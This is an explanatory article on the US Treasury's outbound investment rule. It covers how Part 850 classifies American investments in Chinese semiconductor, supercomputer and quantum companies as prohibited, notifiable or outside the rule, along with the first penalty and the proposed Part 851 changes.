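# Semiconductor and quantum provisions of the US Treasury outbound investment rule

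## Deciding whether a deal is covered

The Outbound Investment Security Program is a set of US Treasury regulations that bans some American investments in Chinese technology companies and requires notice of others. It took effect on 2 January 2025 and covers semiconductors, quantum technology and artificial intelligence. Lawyers cite it as Part 850, from its place in the Code of Federal Regulations. The rules treat Hong Kong and Macau as part of China. Investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is banned, reportable or neither, and they risk a fine if they get it wrong. The programme has no case-by-case review like the one that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency body, carries out for some foreign purchases of American businesses.

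### Why the rule exists

President Joe Biden started the programme on 9 August 2023 with Executive Order 14105, which declared a national emergency over China's progress in technologies with military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber uses. Treasury took two rounds of public comment and issued the final rule on 28 October 2024. In the preamble, the U.S. Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), officials worried that American investors bring "intangible benefits" as well as money, including prestige, help with management, introductions to other investors and to skilled recruits, access to markets and easier financing later on. This concern largely explains why the rule covers private stakes, new plants and joint ventures but not most purchases of listed shares, where the buyer contributes little besides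 cash.

### Who is investing

The rule binds "US persons". The U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) applies the term to American citizens and permanent residents, entities organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. A foreign employee of a foreign company is therefore a US person during a business trip to New York, but the trip does not make the employer one.

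A foreign subsidiary of an American company is not a US person, but its parent must report any deal by the subsidiary that the parent would have to report if it made the deal itself. The parent must also take "all reasonable steps" to stop any deal by the subsidiary that would be illegal for a US person. To judge those steps, Treasury considers whether the parent used its voting rights, trained staff, kept written controls and audited them.

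An individual US person with decision-making power at a foreign company or fund also may not "knowingly direct" a deal that the rule would forbid a US person to make. In Treasury's example, an American officer on a foreign company's investment committee breaks the rule by voting to buy shares in a private Chinese developer of quantum computers. An officer who stays out of the deliberations, negotiations and paperwork does not break it, and neither does an accountant or lawyer who advises on the deal without any power to decide it.

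### What kind of deal it is

Part 850 applies only to a "covered transaction", and there are six kinds:

- buying equity, or an interest that can turn into equity, such as convertible debt;
- lending on terms that give the lender certain rights of an owner, for example a share of profits;
- converting such an interest into equity;
- acquiring, leasing or developing operations, land or other assets in China, where the investor knows or plans that a Chinese company will carry on a listed technology activity as a result;
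- entering a joint venture;
- joining a non-US investment fund as a limited partner, meaning an investor who supplies money but does not run the fund, where the fund is likely to invest in Chinese companies in the three sectors and later makes a deal of a covered kind.

A lender who reports a convertible loan must report again when the loan converts to shares, if the borrower is still doing the same work. For a new plant, a plan to carry out a listed activity there is enough to make the deal covered. For example, an American who buys an ordinary Chinese factory after studying how to refit it for a listed activity and raising finance on that basis has made a covered transaction, even if the refit never happens.

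Investing through an intermediary does not avoid the rule. Buying into a shell company set up to hold shares in a Chinese chip maker counts as buying those shares. A non-Chinese operating company with Chinese subsidiaries in the listed technologies is a harder case. According to the U.S. Treasury Department, an American may generally invest in the parent even knowing that the subsidiaries exist. But if the parent's prospectus states that it is raising money partly to fund them, the investment becomes an indirect covered transaction.

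The rule mostly does not cover services. A bank that transfers the purchase money is not making a covered transaction, and a bank that underwrites a share offering makes one only if it takes shares itself. The rule also does not cover technology licences, consulting agreements or procurement contracts unless the parties use them to evade it. This is slightly at odds with the argument for the rule, since a consultant can supply the same managerial help as an investor. Export controls and sanctions apply separately and may cover a contract that the investment rule does not.

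### Who receives the money

The other party must be a "covered foreign person", which normally means a company that has a qualifying connection to China and carries on a listed activity. A company has that connection if it is incorporated or headquartered in China, if its principal place of business is there, if the Chinese government controls it, or if Chinese persons hold at least 50 percent of its equity, its voting interest or the voting power of its board. In one of Treasury's examples, a company based elsewhere has ten directors with equal votes. Six are Chinese citizens with no American citizenship or residence, so the company counts as Chinese.

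For chip companies, the listed activities follow the stages of manufacture. In design, engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out a circuit, often with billions of transistors, and test it in simulation. In fabrication, a plant builds the circuit on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, using machines known as front-end equipment. These machines deposit films of material, print patterns on them with light and etch away the exposed areas, repeating the steps for many layers. In packaging, a factory cuts the wafer into separate chips and gives each a protective housing and electrical connections. Advanced packaging joins several chips side by side on a shared base or in a stack. AI processors depend on it because it puts high-bandwidth memory (HBM), itself a stack of memory chips, beside the processor. Few companies perform every stage, and many design firms own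 no factory and send their designs to a contract manufacturer, so an investor has to find out which stages a target performs.

Covered foreign person status depends on performing a listed activity, so a Chinese firm that only buys advanced chips or other listed products is not covered on that ground. A subsidiary does not inherit the status from its parent, so a Chinese company with no listed activity is not covered even if a covered company owns all of it.

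Covered status can pass upward, though. A company anywhere in the world becomes a covered foreign person if it holds an interest in one or more covered companies and they account for more than half of its revenue, net income, capital expenditure or operating expenses. In an example from the U.S. Treasury Department, a holding company draws 30 percent of its net income from one covered company and 21 percent from another, with at least $50,000 coming from each. The total is 51 percent, so the holding company is covered. If the 30 percent were a share of capital expenditure instead, the two figures could not be added, because they measure different things, and the holding company would not be covered. The test uses figures from the most recent year with audited accounts.

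### What the investor knows

Treasury publishes no list of covered companies, so whether a deal is covered depends largely on what the investor knew when it was made. Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable and anything a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have revealed, so an investor gains nothing by not asking.

When Treasury judges an investor's inquiry, it considers the questions the investor asked the target, the contractual assurances it sought, its use of public records and commercial databases, and its response to warning signs such as evasive answers. A written assurance from the target that it does no covered work is useful evidence but not a safe harbour. An investor who inquired properly but still missed a covered activity does not break the rule by going ahead with the deal.

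The test applies at the time of the transaction. If a target moves into advanced chips two years later, the investor had no duty to monitor for this, provided the change was not foreseeable at the start. But an investor who later gains actual knowledge of a fact that would have made the original deal reportable or illegal must notify Treasury within 30 days.

### Which deals are excepted

The most important exception is for publicly traded securities. An American may generally buy exchange-traded shares in a company whose private shares would be off limits, so whether a Chinese chip maker is listed matters to American investors. Like the version in Treasury's June 2024 draft, the exception does not cover a purchase that gives the buyer rights beyond standard minority shareholder protections.

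Several narrower exceptions apply to private deals. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) lists limited partner investments of $2 million or less, or of any size where the fund gives certain contractual assurances, and shares or options that employees receive as pay. An American parent may keep financing a Chinese subsidiary's covered work if the subsidiary was already doing it before 2 January 2025, and may fund new lines of business that are not covered. Money promised to a fund before that date and called later is also exempt. This exemption does not extend to a purchase of a particular company that closed on or after 2 January 2025, even if the contract was signed earlier. The Treasury secretary can also exempt a deal in the national interest.

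Whether the exception for listed shares is too generous depends on whether the harm comes from investors' money or from their advice and contacts. If it comes from advice and contacts, an index fund with a tiny stake in a listed company does little harm. One commenter on the 2024 draft took the other view and wanted dangerous companies cut off from all American investors and capital markets. The Congressional Research Service has also told Congress that exceptions for passive investment might let American money support Chinese technology with both civilian and military uses. Treasury's argument about intangible benefits does not really answer that objection, because a chip maker can use capital from any investor.

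### Ban, notice and penalty

A covered transaction is either prohibited or notifiable. For chip companies, the category usually depends on technical thresholds. However, according to the U.S. Treasury Department, an otherwise notifiable deal is prohibited if the target is on any of several government lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List (foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions), its Military End User List, and Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies.

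An investor in a notifiable deal must file a notice electronically within 30 days after completion. Treasury acknowledges receipt and may ask questions, but it does not approve the deal, and a lack of further response does not mean the investor classified the deal correctly.

The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Notice on Penalty Inflation Adjustments for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) set the dollar figure through 14 January 2026, and the department's *Outbound Investment Program* page lists no later adjustment. Treasury can also force an investor to sell a prohibited stake. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation.

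### The record so far

The U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months or so. They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals, and all concerned chips or AI. The lack of quantum notifications is expected because Part 850 bans covered quantum investments outright and has no notice category for them. The count also doesn't show how many deals investors abandoned because of the ban, or how many they should have reported but did not.

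At least one belonged in the last group. Amidi, LLC is the parent of the organisation behind the start-up investor Plug and Play Tech Center. On 19 April 2025 a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a private Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. The investment was allowed, but Amidi had to report it and did not. Treasury found the deal through its own monitoring and in July 2026 fined Amidi $200,000, the programme's first civil penalty. It made the penalty public on 7 October in a release that Targeted News Service carried. Newsroom America's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) gives the details, based on Treasury's announcement.

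The fine was more than twice the investment and a little over half of the $377,700 maximum. This is only one case, and it concerned AI rather than chips, but it gives investors reason not to assume that Treasury will overlook a small stake or one that a subsidiary bought. An earlier sign of such monitoring came when Foreign Investment Watch (2025) reported that Treasury had contacted the venture capital firm Benchmark about its investment in the AI company Manus.

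### The proposed replacement

Part 850 is based on the emergency that Biden declared in 2023. Congress put the programme into statute on 18 December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (the COINS Act), whose provisions last seven years. The Act also requires new regulations, which Treasury proposed as Part 851 on 22 October 2026. Comments are due by 7 December 2026. *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (Wiley, 2026) gives 13 March 2027 as the deadline for the final version. Part 850 remains in force until that version takes effect, and the new rules will not apply to earlier deals.

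The proposal keeps the general framework of banning some deals and requiring notice of others, but would widen several of the tests above. It would add Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries of concern. Congress also named Venezuela in the Act, but the law firm Wiley does not list it among the countries in the proposal.

The Act may also cover more companies based outside those countries. At present, the rule generally does not cover a company that is less than half Chinese-owned unless the Chinese government controls it. Under the Act, as the Congressional Research Service reads it, a company can also qualify because it is "subject to direction or control" by, for instance, a Chinese firm or a member of the Chinese Communist Party. An investor would then have to find out who directs a company as well as who owns it, and share registers list only the owners. The Act allows but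 does not require Treasury to publish a database of covered companies, which would make this easier.

A senior American executive at a foreign firm who directs a notifiable deal by that firm does not currently have to report the deal to Treasury, because the rule on directing applies only to prohibited deals. The Act makes knowingly directing a notifiable deal a covered transaction, so the executive would have to report it. The Act also provides an exemption for deals below a value that Treasury is to set, which may give small investors some relief. A threshold of $100,000, for example, would have spared Amidi its fine.

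## Sorting chip companies

A chip company's treatment under Part 850 depends on the work it does. To classify a target, an investor lists the stages of manufacture the company performs, applies the strictest treatment that any of them triggers, and then checks several government lists for the company. One prohibited activity is enough to prohibit investment in the whole company. The regulation sets no minimum share of revenue, so a contract manufacturer that earns nearly all its money from old designs is still prohibited if it runs one small advanced line.

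In his executive order, Biden told the Treasury Department to ban investment in technologies that pose a "particularly acute" threat and to require notice of investment in those that "may contribute" to the threat. The department says the danger with chips is that greater computing power will help China build better weapons and break codes. Most of the thresholds below are therefore meant to separate advanced chips from ordinary ones.

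### What counts as doing the work

Each threshold in Part 850 depends on a specific activity. For design software and manufacturing equipment, the activities include "develop" and "produce". The U.S. Treasury defines developing to include every stage before serial production, from design research to prototype testing and pilot production. Producing includes later stages, such as manufacture, assembly, testing and quality assurance. A start-up with one prototype etching machine and no customers is therefore already developing equipment.

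For chips themselves, the rule uses the verbs "design", "fabricate" and "package". To fabricate is to form devices such as transistors and diodes on a wafer. A company that only grows and polishes blank wafers does not fabricate chips, and a plant that only adds metal wiring to devices formed at another plant does not seem to either. "Package" has its usual industry meaning of housing and connecting the cut chip.

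The regulation does not define "design" or "integrated circuit". The missing definition of "integrated circuit" matters to companies that make LEDs or single power transistors, since they can argue that one device is not a circuit.

The thresholds differ between activities such as design and fabrication, so two companies working on the same chip can fall into different groups. Suppose a Chinese firm designs a phone processor and has a Taiwanese factory make it on a 5-nanometre process. If the processor is below the performance limit for designs, a US investment in the firm is notifiable. An investment in a Chinese factory making the same processor would be prohibited, because 5 nanometres is well within the ban on advanced fabrication.

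### Design and the performance limit

Investment in a company is prohibited if the company designs any chip that meets or exceeds the performance parameters in ECCN 3A090.a, the Commerce Department's export-control entry for the most powerful AI chips, or any chip built to run at 4.5 kelvin or below. Investment in a company that designs only other chips is notifiable.

The limits come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from Commerce's export-control agency. A chip meets them in either of two ways:

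- its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more; or
- its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 5.92 or more.

The formulas are:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and AI models consist largely of these operations. The formula doubles the rate because each operation contains both a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers usually advertise a figure that already counts both, so an investor can usually just multiply the advertised rate by the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The calculation ignores the higher speeds that some manufacturers quote for "sparse" data, where the chip skips zeros. The applicable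 die area is the area, in square millimetres, of the logic chips that use non-planar transistors (described below).

Nvidia's A100, a data-centre processor from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a die of about 826 square millimetres. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the 4,800 threshold. Its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04, so it meets the second test too. The rule would prohibit US investment in a Chinese company that designed an equivalent chip.

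Nvidia later designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a die of about 814 square millimetres, which gives a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.91. Its TPP is above 1,600, but its density is too low, so it meets neither test. An investment in a Chinese designer of an equivalent chip would be notifiable.

The density test prevents a designer from splitting one powerful processor into several small ones that each stay below 4,800. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 on a 300-square-millimetre die has a density of 6.67, which reaches the limit. If the same circuit took up 400 square millimetres, its density would be 5 and it would fall below the limit. An investor needs the die area, which companies often do not disclose, only when the TPP is between 1,600 and 4,800.

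In that middle range, Commerce has a second paragraph, 3A090.b, for somewhat less powerful chips, which Part 850 does not incorporate. An American may therefore invest in a company that designs such chips, but must file a notice afterwards, even though Commerce restricts exports of these chips to China. Commerce also exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as many gaming processors. Part 850 refers only to the entry's "performance parameters" and does not mention this exemption, so a cautious investor would assume that it does not apply.

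Part 850 cites 3A090.a by number without giving a date. On the ordinary reading, the design limit therefore changes whenever Commerce amends that entry, and the version in force on the day of the deal applies. Changes to Commerce's other controls do not affect the limit. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) put its new controls on high-bandwidth memory in a separate paragraph, which the outbound rule does not cite. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that Commerce's November 2026 rule narrows the ways to rebut a presumption that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a. It is less clear that this export presumption binds an investor.

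### Fabrication

Part 850 sets the fabrication thresholds as specific numbers, so they stay the same until Treasury changes them. Part 850 and the export controls once used the same measure for advanced working memory. They no longer match because Commerce replaced its version in December 2024 with tests based on memory cell area and storage density, while Treasury kept its existing threshold.

The rule prohibits investment in a plant that makes logic chips, which process data, if the plant uses a production node of 16/14 nanometres or less, or non-planar transistors at any node. Node names are manufacturers' labels for successive generations of technology and no longer match a particular length on the chip. In a non-planar transistor, the part that carries the current stands up from the wafer, usually as a thin fin, which gives better control over the current. The transistor test makes it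 harder for a plant to escape the ban by giving an advanced process an older-sounding name.

The ban also mentions fully depleted silicon-on-insulator circuits, which have flat transistors on a very thin layer of silicon. The most natural reading is that it covers them only at 16/14 nanometres or less. A 22-nanometre plant of this kind would then be notifiable, but the loose wording makes that classification risky.

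The rule sets separate thresholds for two types of memory chip. NAND flash keeps data when the power is off, and manufacturers increase its capacity by stacking layers of cells. Investment in a plant making NAND with 128 layers or more is prohibited. DRAM is a computer's working memory and is measured by half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring features in a repeating pattern. Investment in a plant making DRAM at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less is prohibited. Investment in a plant making older generations of either type is notifiable.

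Gallium-based compound semiconductors, graphene transistors and carbon nanotubes trigger the ban at any size or speed. Gallium compounds are by far the most important commercially, with uses from military radar to phone chargers, and Part 850 applies equally to plants making charger circuits and plants making radar circuits. This ban covers only fabrication, so a company that designs gallium-based circuits and has them made elsewhere is notifiable, provided the designs do not meet the performance limit.

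### Packaging

US investment in a company that uses advanced packaging is prohibited, whatever chips the company packages, while investment in one that does only ordinary packaging requires notifying the Treasury. Packaging counts as advanced if it supports side-by-side (2.5D) or stacked (3D) assembly. The regulation's examples include bonding chips or wafers directly together and connecting them through vertical wires in the silicon.

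The rule sorts packaging companies by the technique they use, not by the power of the finished product. Many phone cameras use an image sensor bonded to a second chip, and on the regulation's wording, investment in a company that does this bonding seems to be prohibited. Investment in a company that puts a powerful processor into a conventional package is only notifiable.

### Design software and equipment

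The rule prohibits covered transactions involving companies that develop or produce EDA software for integrated circuits or advanced packaging, front-end equipment for volume fabrication, or equipment for volume advanced packaging. The prohibition also applies to companies that develop or produce any material, software, technology or other item designed exclusively for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on the most advanced chips.

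None of these activities has a notifiable version. The notice provision for chips covers only the design, fabrication and packaging that the bans leave out. The bans on EDA and front-end equipment have no performance threshold, so they cover less advanced products too, leaving none to report. Treasury probably omitted a threshold because the customer largely decides how advanced the resulting chip will be. The same design program can lay out a washing-machine controller or an AI processor, and many etching and deposition machines work for several generations of chip.

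Suppliers that miss the bans fall outside the rule altogether. They include makers of:

- machines for ordinary packaging;
- machines that test finished chips;
- laboratory equipment that is not designed for volume production;
- software for laying out circuit boards;
- chemicals, gases and blank wafers, unless they are exclusively for EUV.

A distributor that resells another company's EDA software without modifying it also appears to be outside the rule, because it neither develops nor produces the software. A company that only tests chips for other manufacturers is outside the rule because the definition of "produce" includes testing but the definition of "package" does not.

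As a result, an American must report a stake in a Chinese company that packages the simplest chips, but not a stake in the company that supplies its packaging machines. A table by the law firm Pillsbury shows the same gap, listing only design, fabrication and packaging in the notice column for semiconductors.

### The list check

A company whose work makes it notifiable is still off limits if it is on the Entity List, the Military End User List or Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies. The final text, which the law firm WilmerHale (2024) published in a comparison with the draft, also bars the deal if the company is:

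- a "military-intelligence end user" as Commerce defines the term;
- on Treasury's main sanctions list, or at least 50 percent owned by parties on it; or
- a foreign terrorist organisation designated by the State Department.

Searching for the company's name is not enough, because a company can fall into the military-intelligence category by meeting a definition, and the ownership test for sanctions requires the investor to know who the shareholders are.

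Whether a company is on the Entity List matters only if it carries on an activity the rule covers. A Chinese maker of chip-testing machines stays outside Part 850 even if it is on the list, although other laws may restrict dealings with it. The rule does prohibit investment in a maker of simple 90-nanometre chips that is on the list.

Part 851 would add the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after the section of the 2021 defence act that requires it. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) also mentions a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies of concern. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), a notifiable deal would become prohibited if any affiliate or subsidiary of the target appeared on one of the lists, even if the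 target itself did not. An investor in a small chip designer that belongs to a large conglomerate might therefore have to check every company in the group.

### What else Part 851 would change

The COINS Act sets no chip thresholds. It makes "advanced" semiconductor technology prohibited and semiconductor technology in general notifiable, and it leaves the technical parameters to Treasury. Rhodium Group describes several additions to the prohibited group:

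- **Inputs for deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography.** This is the generation of printing technology before EUV. DUV machines are front-end equipment and so already prohibited, but suppliers of materials for them can currently fall outside the rule. Chinese manufacturers cannot buy EUV machines and have used repeated DUV exposures to make advanced chips, which gives Treasury a reason to care about the older technology.
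- **High-bandwidth memory.** The proposal would name it, although the way manufacturers stack it generally brings them under an existing ban.
- **Radiation-hardened chips.** Satellites and nuclear weapons need chips that keep working under radiation. These are often slow and made on old processes, so thresholds based on speed and size tend to miss them.
- **More compound semiconductors.** Coverage would widen from fabricating gallium-based circuits to developing silicon carbide, gallium nitride and III-V semiconductors (compounds such as indium phosphide). Silicon carbide is common in electric cars, and a company fabricating circuits from it is normally notifiable today.
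- **Photonic circuits, optical components and co-packaged optics.** Photonic circuits carry data as light. Co-packaged optics puts the light-based connections in the same package as a processor or network switch, which saves power in AI data centres.

The notifiable group would also expand to cover the development or production of any other chip, including assembly and testing, along with test equipment, back-end equipment (the machines used after the wafer is finished) and mature-node equipment. This would close most of the gap for suppliers described above. It would also make the list check stricter, because a listed maker of chip-testing machines would move directly from outside the rule to prohibited.

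The new notice category for mature-node equipment may loosen the rule. Part 850 prohibits investment in makers of front-end equipment for volume fabrication, whatever generation of chip the equipment produces. If the new category includes front-end machines, investment in a Chinese company whose tools work only for older chips would require notice instead of being prohibited.

*Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), a reprint of Treasury's announcement, justifies the programme by citing Congress's view that American money should not support an adversary's military modernisation, surveillance or human rights abuses. That is a reason to restrict chip investment, but it does not explain specific choices, such as setting the NAND threshold at 128 layers or grouping silicon carbide with AI processors.

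The objections are also general. Commenters on the 2024 draft asked the U.S. Treasury Department for clearer definitions and a rule no more burdensome than necessary. One argued that national security depends on a healthy American semiconductor industry. WilmerHale expects the new proposal to create more compliance work for investors with exposure to China.

The rule needs thresholds for chips even though they become outdated, as the change in Commerce's DRAM test shows. Without them, it would have to ban investment in every chip company, including makers of the simplest parts, or in none. The proposal does drop the computing-power thresholds for AI systems, which Rhodium Group takes as recognition that AI is moving too fast for a single benchmark.

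The table compares the two rules before the list check. The last column follows Rhodium Group's account of the proposal, and a dash means the account lists no change.

| Company's activity | Part 850 (in force) | Part 851 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Develops or produces EDA software for chips or advanced packaging | Prohibited | – |
| Develops or produces front-end equipment for volume fabrication | Prohibited | Possibly notifiable if mature-node |
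| Develops or produces equipment for volume advanced packaging | Prohibited | – |
| Develops or produces test equipment or other back-end equipment | Outside | Notifiable |
| Develops or produces items exclusively for EUV | Prohibited | – |
| Supplies materials for DUV | Outside | Prohibited |
| Designs chips at or above 3A090.a | Prohibited | – |
| Fabricates logic at 16/14 nm or less, or with non-planar transistors | Prohibited | – |
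| Fabricates NAND with 128 or more layers, or DRAM at 18 nm half-pitch or less | Prohibited | – |
| Fabricates gallium-based, graphene or nanotube circuits | Prohibited | – |
| Designs gallium nitride circuits below 3A090.a | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| Designs or fabricates silicon carbide circuits | Normally notifiable | Prohibited |
| Makes radiation-hardened chips on older processes | Notifiable | Prohibited |
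| Uses advanced packaging | Prohibited | – |
| Designs, fabricates or conventionally packages any other chip | Notifiable | Notifiable |
| Only tests chips for others | Outside | Notifiable |

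## Sorting supercomputer and quantum companies

Part 850 has no notifiable group for supercomputers or quantum technology. Investment in a company that meets any of the tests below is prohibited, and a company that meets none of them is outside the rule unless it also does covered chip or AI work. For example, an American must report a stake in a Chinese designer of washing-machine chips, but not one in a Chinese company that assembles computers just under the supercomputer limit.

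### The supercomputer limit

According to Pillsbury's table of the current rules, the limit applies to a machine with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or at least 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. The machine must also use "advanced integrated circuits", which the regulation does not define.

A petaflop is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second. Precision is the number of bits the machine uses to store each number. Simulations of weather or nuclear explosions often need 64 bits, because small rounding errors build up over a long calculation. AI models can run at much lower precision.

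The space is equal to a 6,400-square-foot floor filled to a height of 6.5 feet, about the height of a computer rack. Treasury's figures match the supercomputer definition that the Commerce Department adopted for its export controls in October 2022. "Theoretical" capacity means the peak rate, so an investor can estimate it by multiplying the number of processors by the speed listed on the manufacturer's datasheet.

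The table does this for two Nvidia processors, the A100 from 2020 and the B300 from 2025. Speeds are in teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop). Nvidia publishes the B300 figures for a set of eight, so the table shows one-eighth of each.

| | A100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit speed | 19.5 | about 1.25 |
| Processors needed for 100 petaflops at 64-bit | 5,129 | about 80,000 |
| 32-bit speed | 19.5 | 75 |
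| Processors needed for 200 petaflops at 32-bit | 10,257 | 2,667 |

A cluster of A100s reaches the 64-bit limit first, at 5,129 processors, while a cluster of B300s reaches the 32-bit limit first, at 2,667. Nvidia removed most of the B300's 64-bit hardware to make room for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, so the 64-bit test alone would cover only the very largest B300 clusters. The space limit makes little difference, because Nvidia sells a version of the B300 in racks of 72, and 2,667 processors would fill only 38 racks.

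The A100 also has a faster mode called TF32, which accepts 32-bit numbers but rounds them before multiplying. If that mode counted as 32-bit precision, 1,283 A100s would be enough to reach the threshold. It probably doesn't count, because "single precision" normally means a standard format that keeps more digits. An investor in a company with a cluster that size would still want advice.

The limit doesn't count speeds at 16 bits and below, where most AI training now happens. A Chinese designer could in principle build an AI processor with very little 32-bit hardware, and a large cluster of these processors would stay under both limits. US investment in the designer would probably still be prohibited, since the performance limit for chips covers every bit length.

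### Who counts as a supercomputer company

The ban covers companies that develop, install, sell or produce such a supercomputer, which is a wider range of activities than it covers for chips and chip-making tools. It therefore includes companies that only resell another company's supercomputer and contractors that only install it. The ban does not extend to resellers of design software.

The rule's list of covered activities does not include using or owning a supercomputer. A Chinese drug company is therefore not covered just for renting time on someone else's machine. A cloud company that assembles its own cluster seems to be covered, because installing a supercomputer is on the list. It is less clear whether the company is covered if it runs thousands of servers separately for different customers. Part 850 does not define "supercomputer", but Commerce's definition describes a typical one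 as a closely connected system, which suggests that a building full of unconnected servers is not one.

Export controls deal with rented computing separately. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes Commerce controls, issued on 16 November 2026, on some foreign data centres that provide remote access to computing power.

### Quantum computers and their parts

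An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both states and can be linked so that measuring one gives information about another. A large, reliable quantum computer would be far faster than any ordinary machine at a few kinds of problem, including the factoring problem behind much current encryption.

Part 850 prohibits investment in a company that develops a quantum computer. The definition covers any computer that calculates with quantum effects such as superposition or entanglement, and sets no minimum size or accuracy. SpinQ, a Shenzhen company, sells desktop machines with two or three qubits for teaching. An ordinary laptop can easily simulate these machines, but as the regulation is worded, an American may not buy a private stake in SpinQ.

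The ban also covers companies that produce critical components for quantum computers. The regulation gives two examples:

- **Dilution refrigerators** cool a chip to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero by mixing two forms of helium. Quantum computers with superconducting qubits need this cold because heat destroys the qubits' state.
- **Two-stage pulse tube cryocoolers** reach about 4 kelvin (4 degrees above absolute zero) by sending pressure waves through helium gas. They usually do the first part of the cooling inside a dilution refrigerator.

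These are only examples, so other components can count too. Some quantum computers hold single atoms in place with lasers, and a company that makes those lasers might be covered, but the regulation does not specify how essential or specialised a component must be. The ban on components has no end-use condition either, so investment in a company that makes pulse tube coolers for telescopes seems to be prohibited, even if the company has never sold one to a quantum laboratory.

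The rule uses only the verb "produce" for components, so a start-up still designing its first refrigerator does not appear to be covered until it moves beyond development. The rule does cover a start-up that is still designing its first quantum computer.

Companies that only use quantum computers, or that write application software for other people's, appear to be outside the rule. So are companies that sell "post-quantum" encryption, which runs on ordinary computers and is meant to withstand attack by quantum ones.

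WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) describes "nearly all" covered quantum computing deals as prohibited under the current rule. Investment in a supplier to the industry can still be notifiable because of the supplier's chip work. For example, investment in a company that designs ordinary room-temperature chips for the electronics around a quantum computer would be notifiable unless those chips count as critical components.

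### Circuits for extreme cold

Part 850's chip provisions include one quantum-related ban, on investment in companies that design or fabricate integrated circuits for operation at 4.5 kelvin or below, whatever the circuits' speed or production node.

Many of these circuits control and read qubits. Engineers usually keep the control electronics at room temperature and run cables down to the qubits, but each cable carries heat into the refrigerator, and a machine with thousands of qubits would need too many cables. Chips that work in the cold can sit close to the qubits and replace much of the cabling. They perform ordinary digital and analogue functions, which is probably why Treasury listed them with other chips. The wording also seems to cover superconducting qubit chips, as well as superconducting logic circuits unrelated to quantum computing.

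Without this provision, many cold control chips would be only notifiable, because they are slow compared with AI processors and factories can make them on old production lines.

### Commerce's thresholds

Commerce regulates exports of quantum computers by size and accuracy. Its rule of September 2024 controls machines with 34 or more qubits, but smaller machines must also be very accurate. The measure is the error rate of a basic operation on two qubits, the controlled-NOT gate:

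| Working qubits | Controlled if the error rate is at or below |
|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.01% |
| 100–199 | 0.1% |
| 200–349 | 0.2% |
| 350–499 | 0.3% |
| 500–699 | 0.4% |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | any error rate |

Commerce also set minimum cooling powers for the refrigerators it controls. It controls a dilution refrigerator, for instance, only if the refrigerator provides at least 600 microwatts of cooling at 0.1 kelvin or below for more than 48 hours. Part 850 covers weaker refrigerators too. Treasury and Commerce both use 4.5 kelvin as the limit for cold circuits, but Commerce's entry covers only CMOS, the standard type of chip circuitry.

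Part 850 may omit the qubit threshold used in export controls because nearly every quantum computer company is working towards the kind of machine that worries Treasury, whereas chips are a large industry with many harmless products. SpinQ's teaching machines are an exception, and a low qubit threshold would have left them out of the rule at little risk. Another possible reason is that an export control applies to a particular machine, whose performance the seller knows, while an investor funds whatever the company builds next, and a company with a 20-qubit machine will probably try to build a bigger one. That reason seems weaker because it also applies to chip designers, and Part 850 gives them a performance limit.

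### Quantum sensors

Quantum sensors use the sensitivity of atoms or light to measure gravity, magnetic fields, motion or time very precisely. Submarines could use them to navigate without satellite signals, and navies might use them to look for submarines. Hospitals can use magnetic sensors to study the brain, and mining companies can use gravity sensors to find ore.

Part 850 prohibits investment in a company that develops or produces a quantum sensing platform only if the company designed the platform, or intends it to be used, for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes. In its first notice, in August 2023, Treasury said an end-use test would exclude commercial sensors, such as those for medicine and geology. The rule does not cover investment in a company that makes gravity sensors only for mining, so an American investor does not have to report it.

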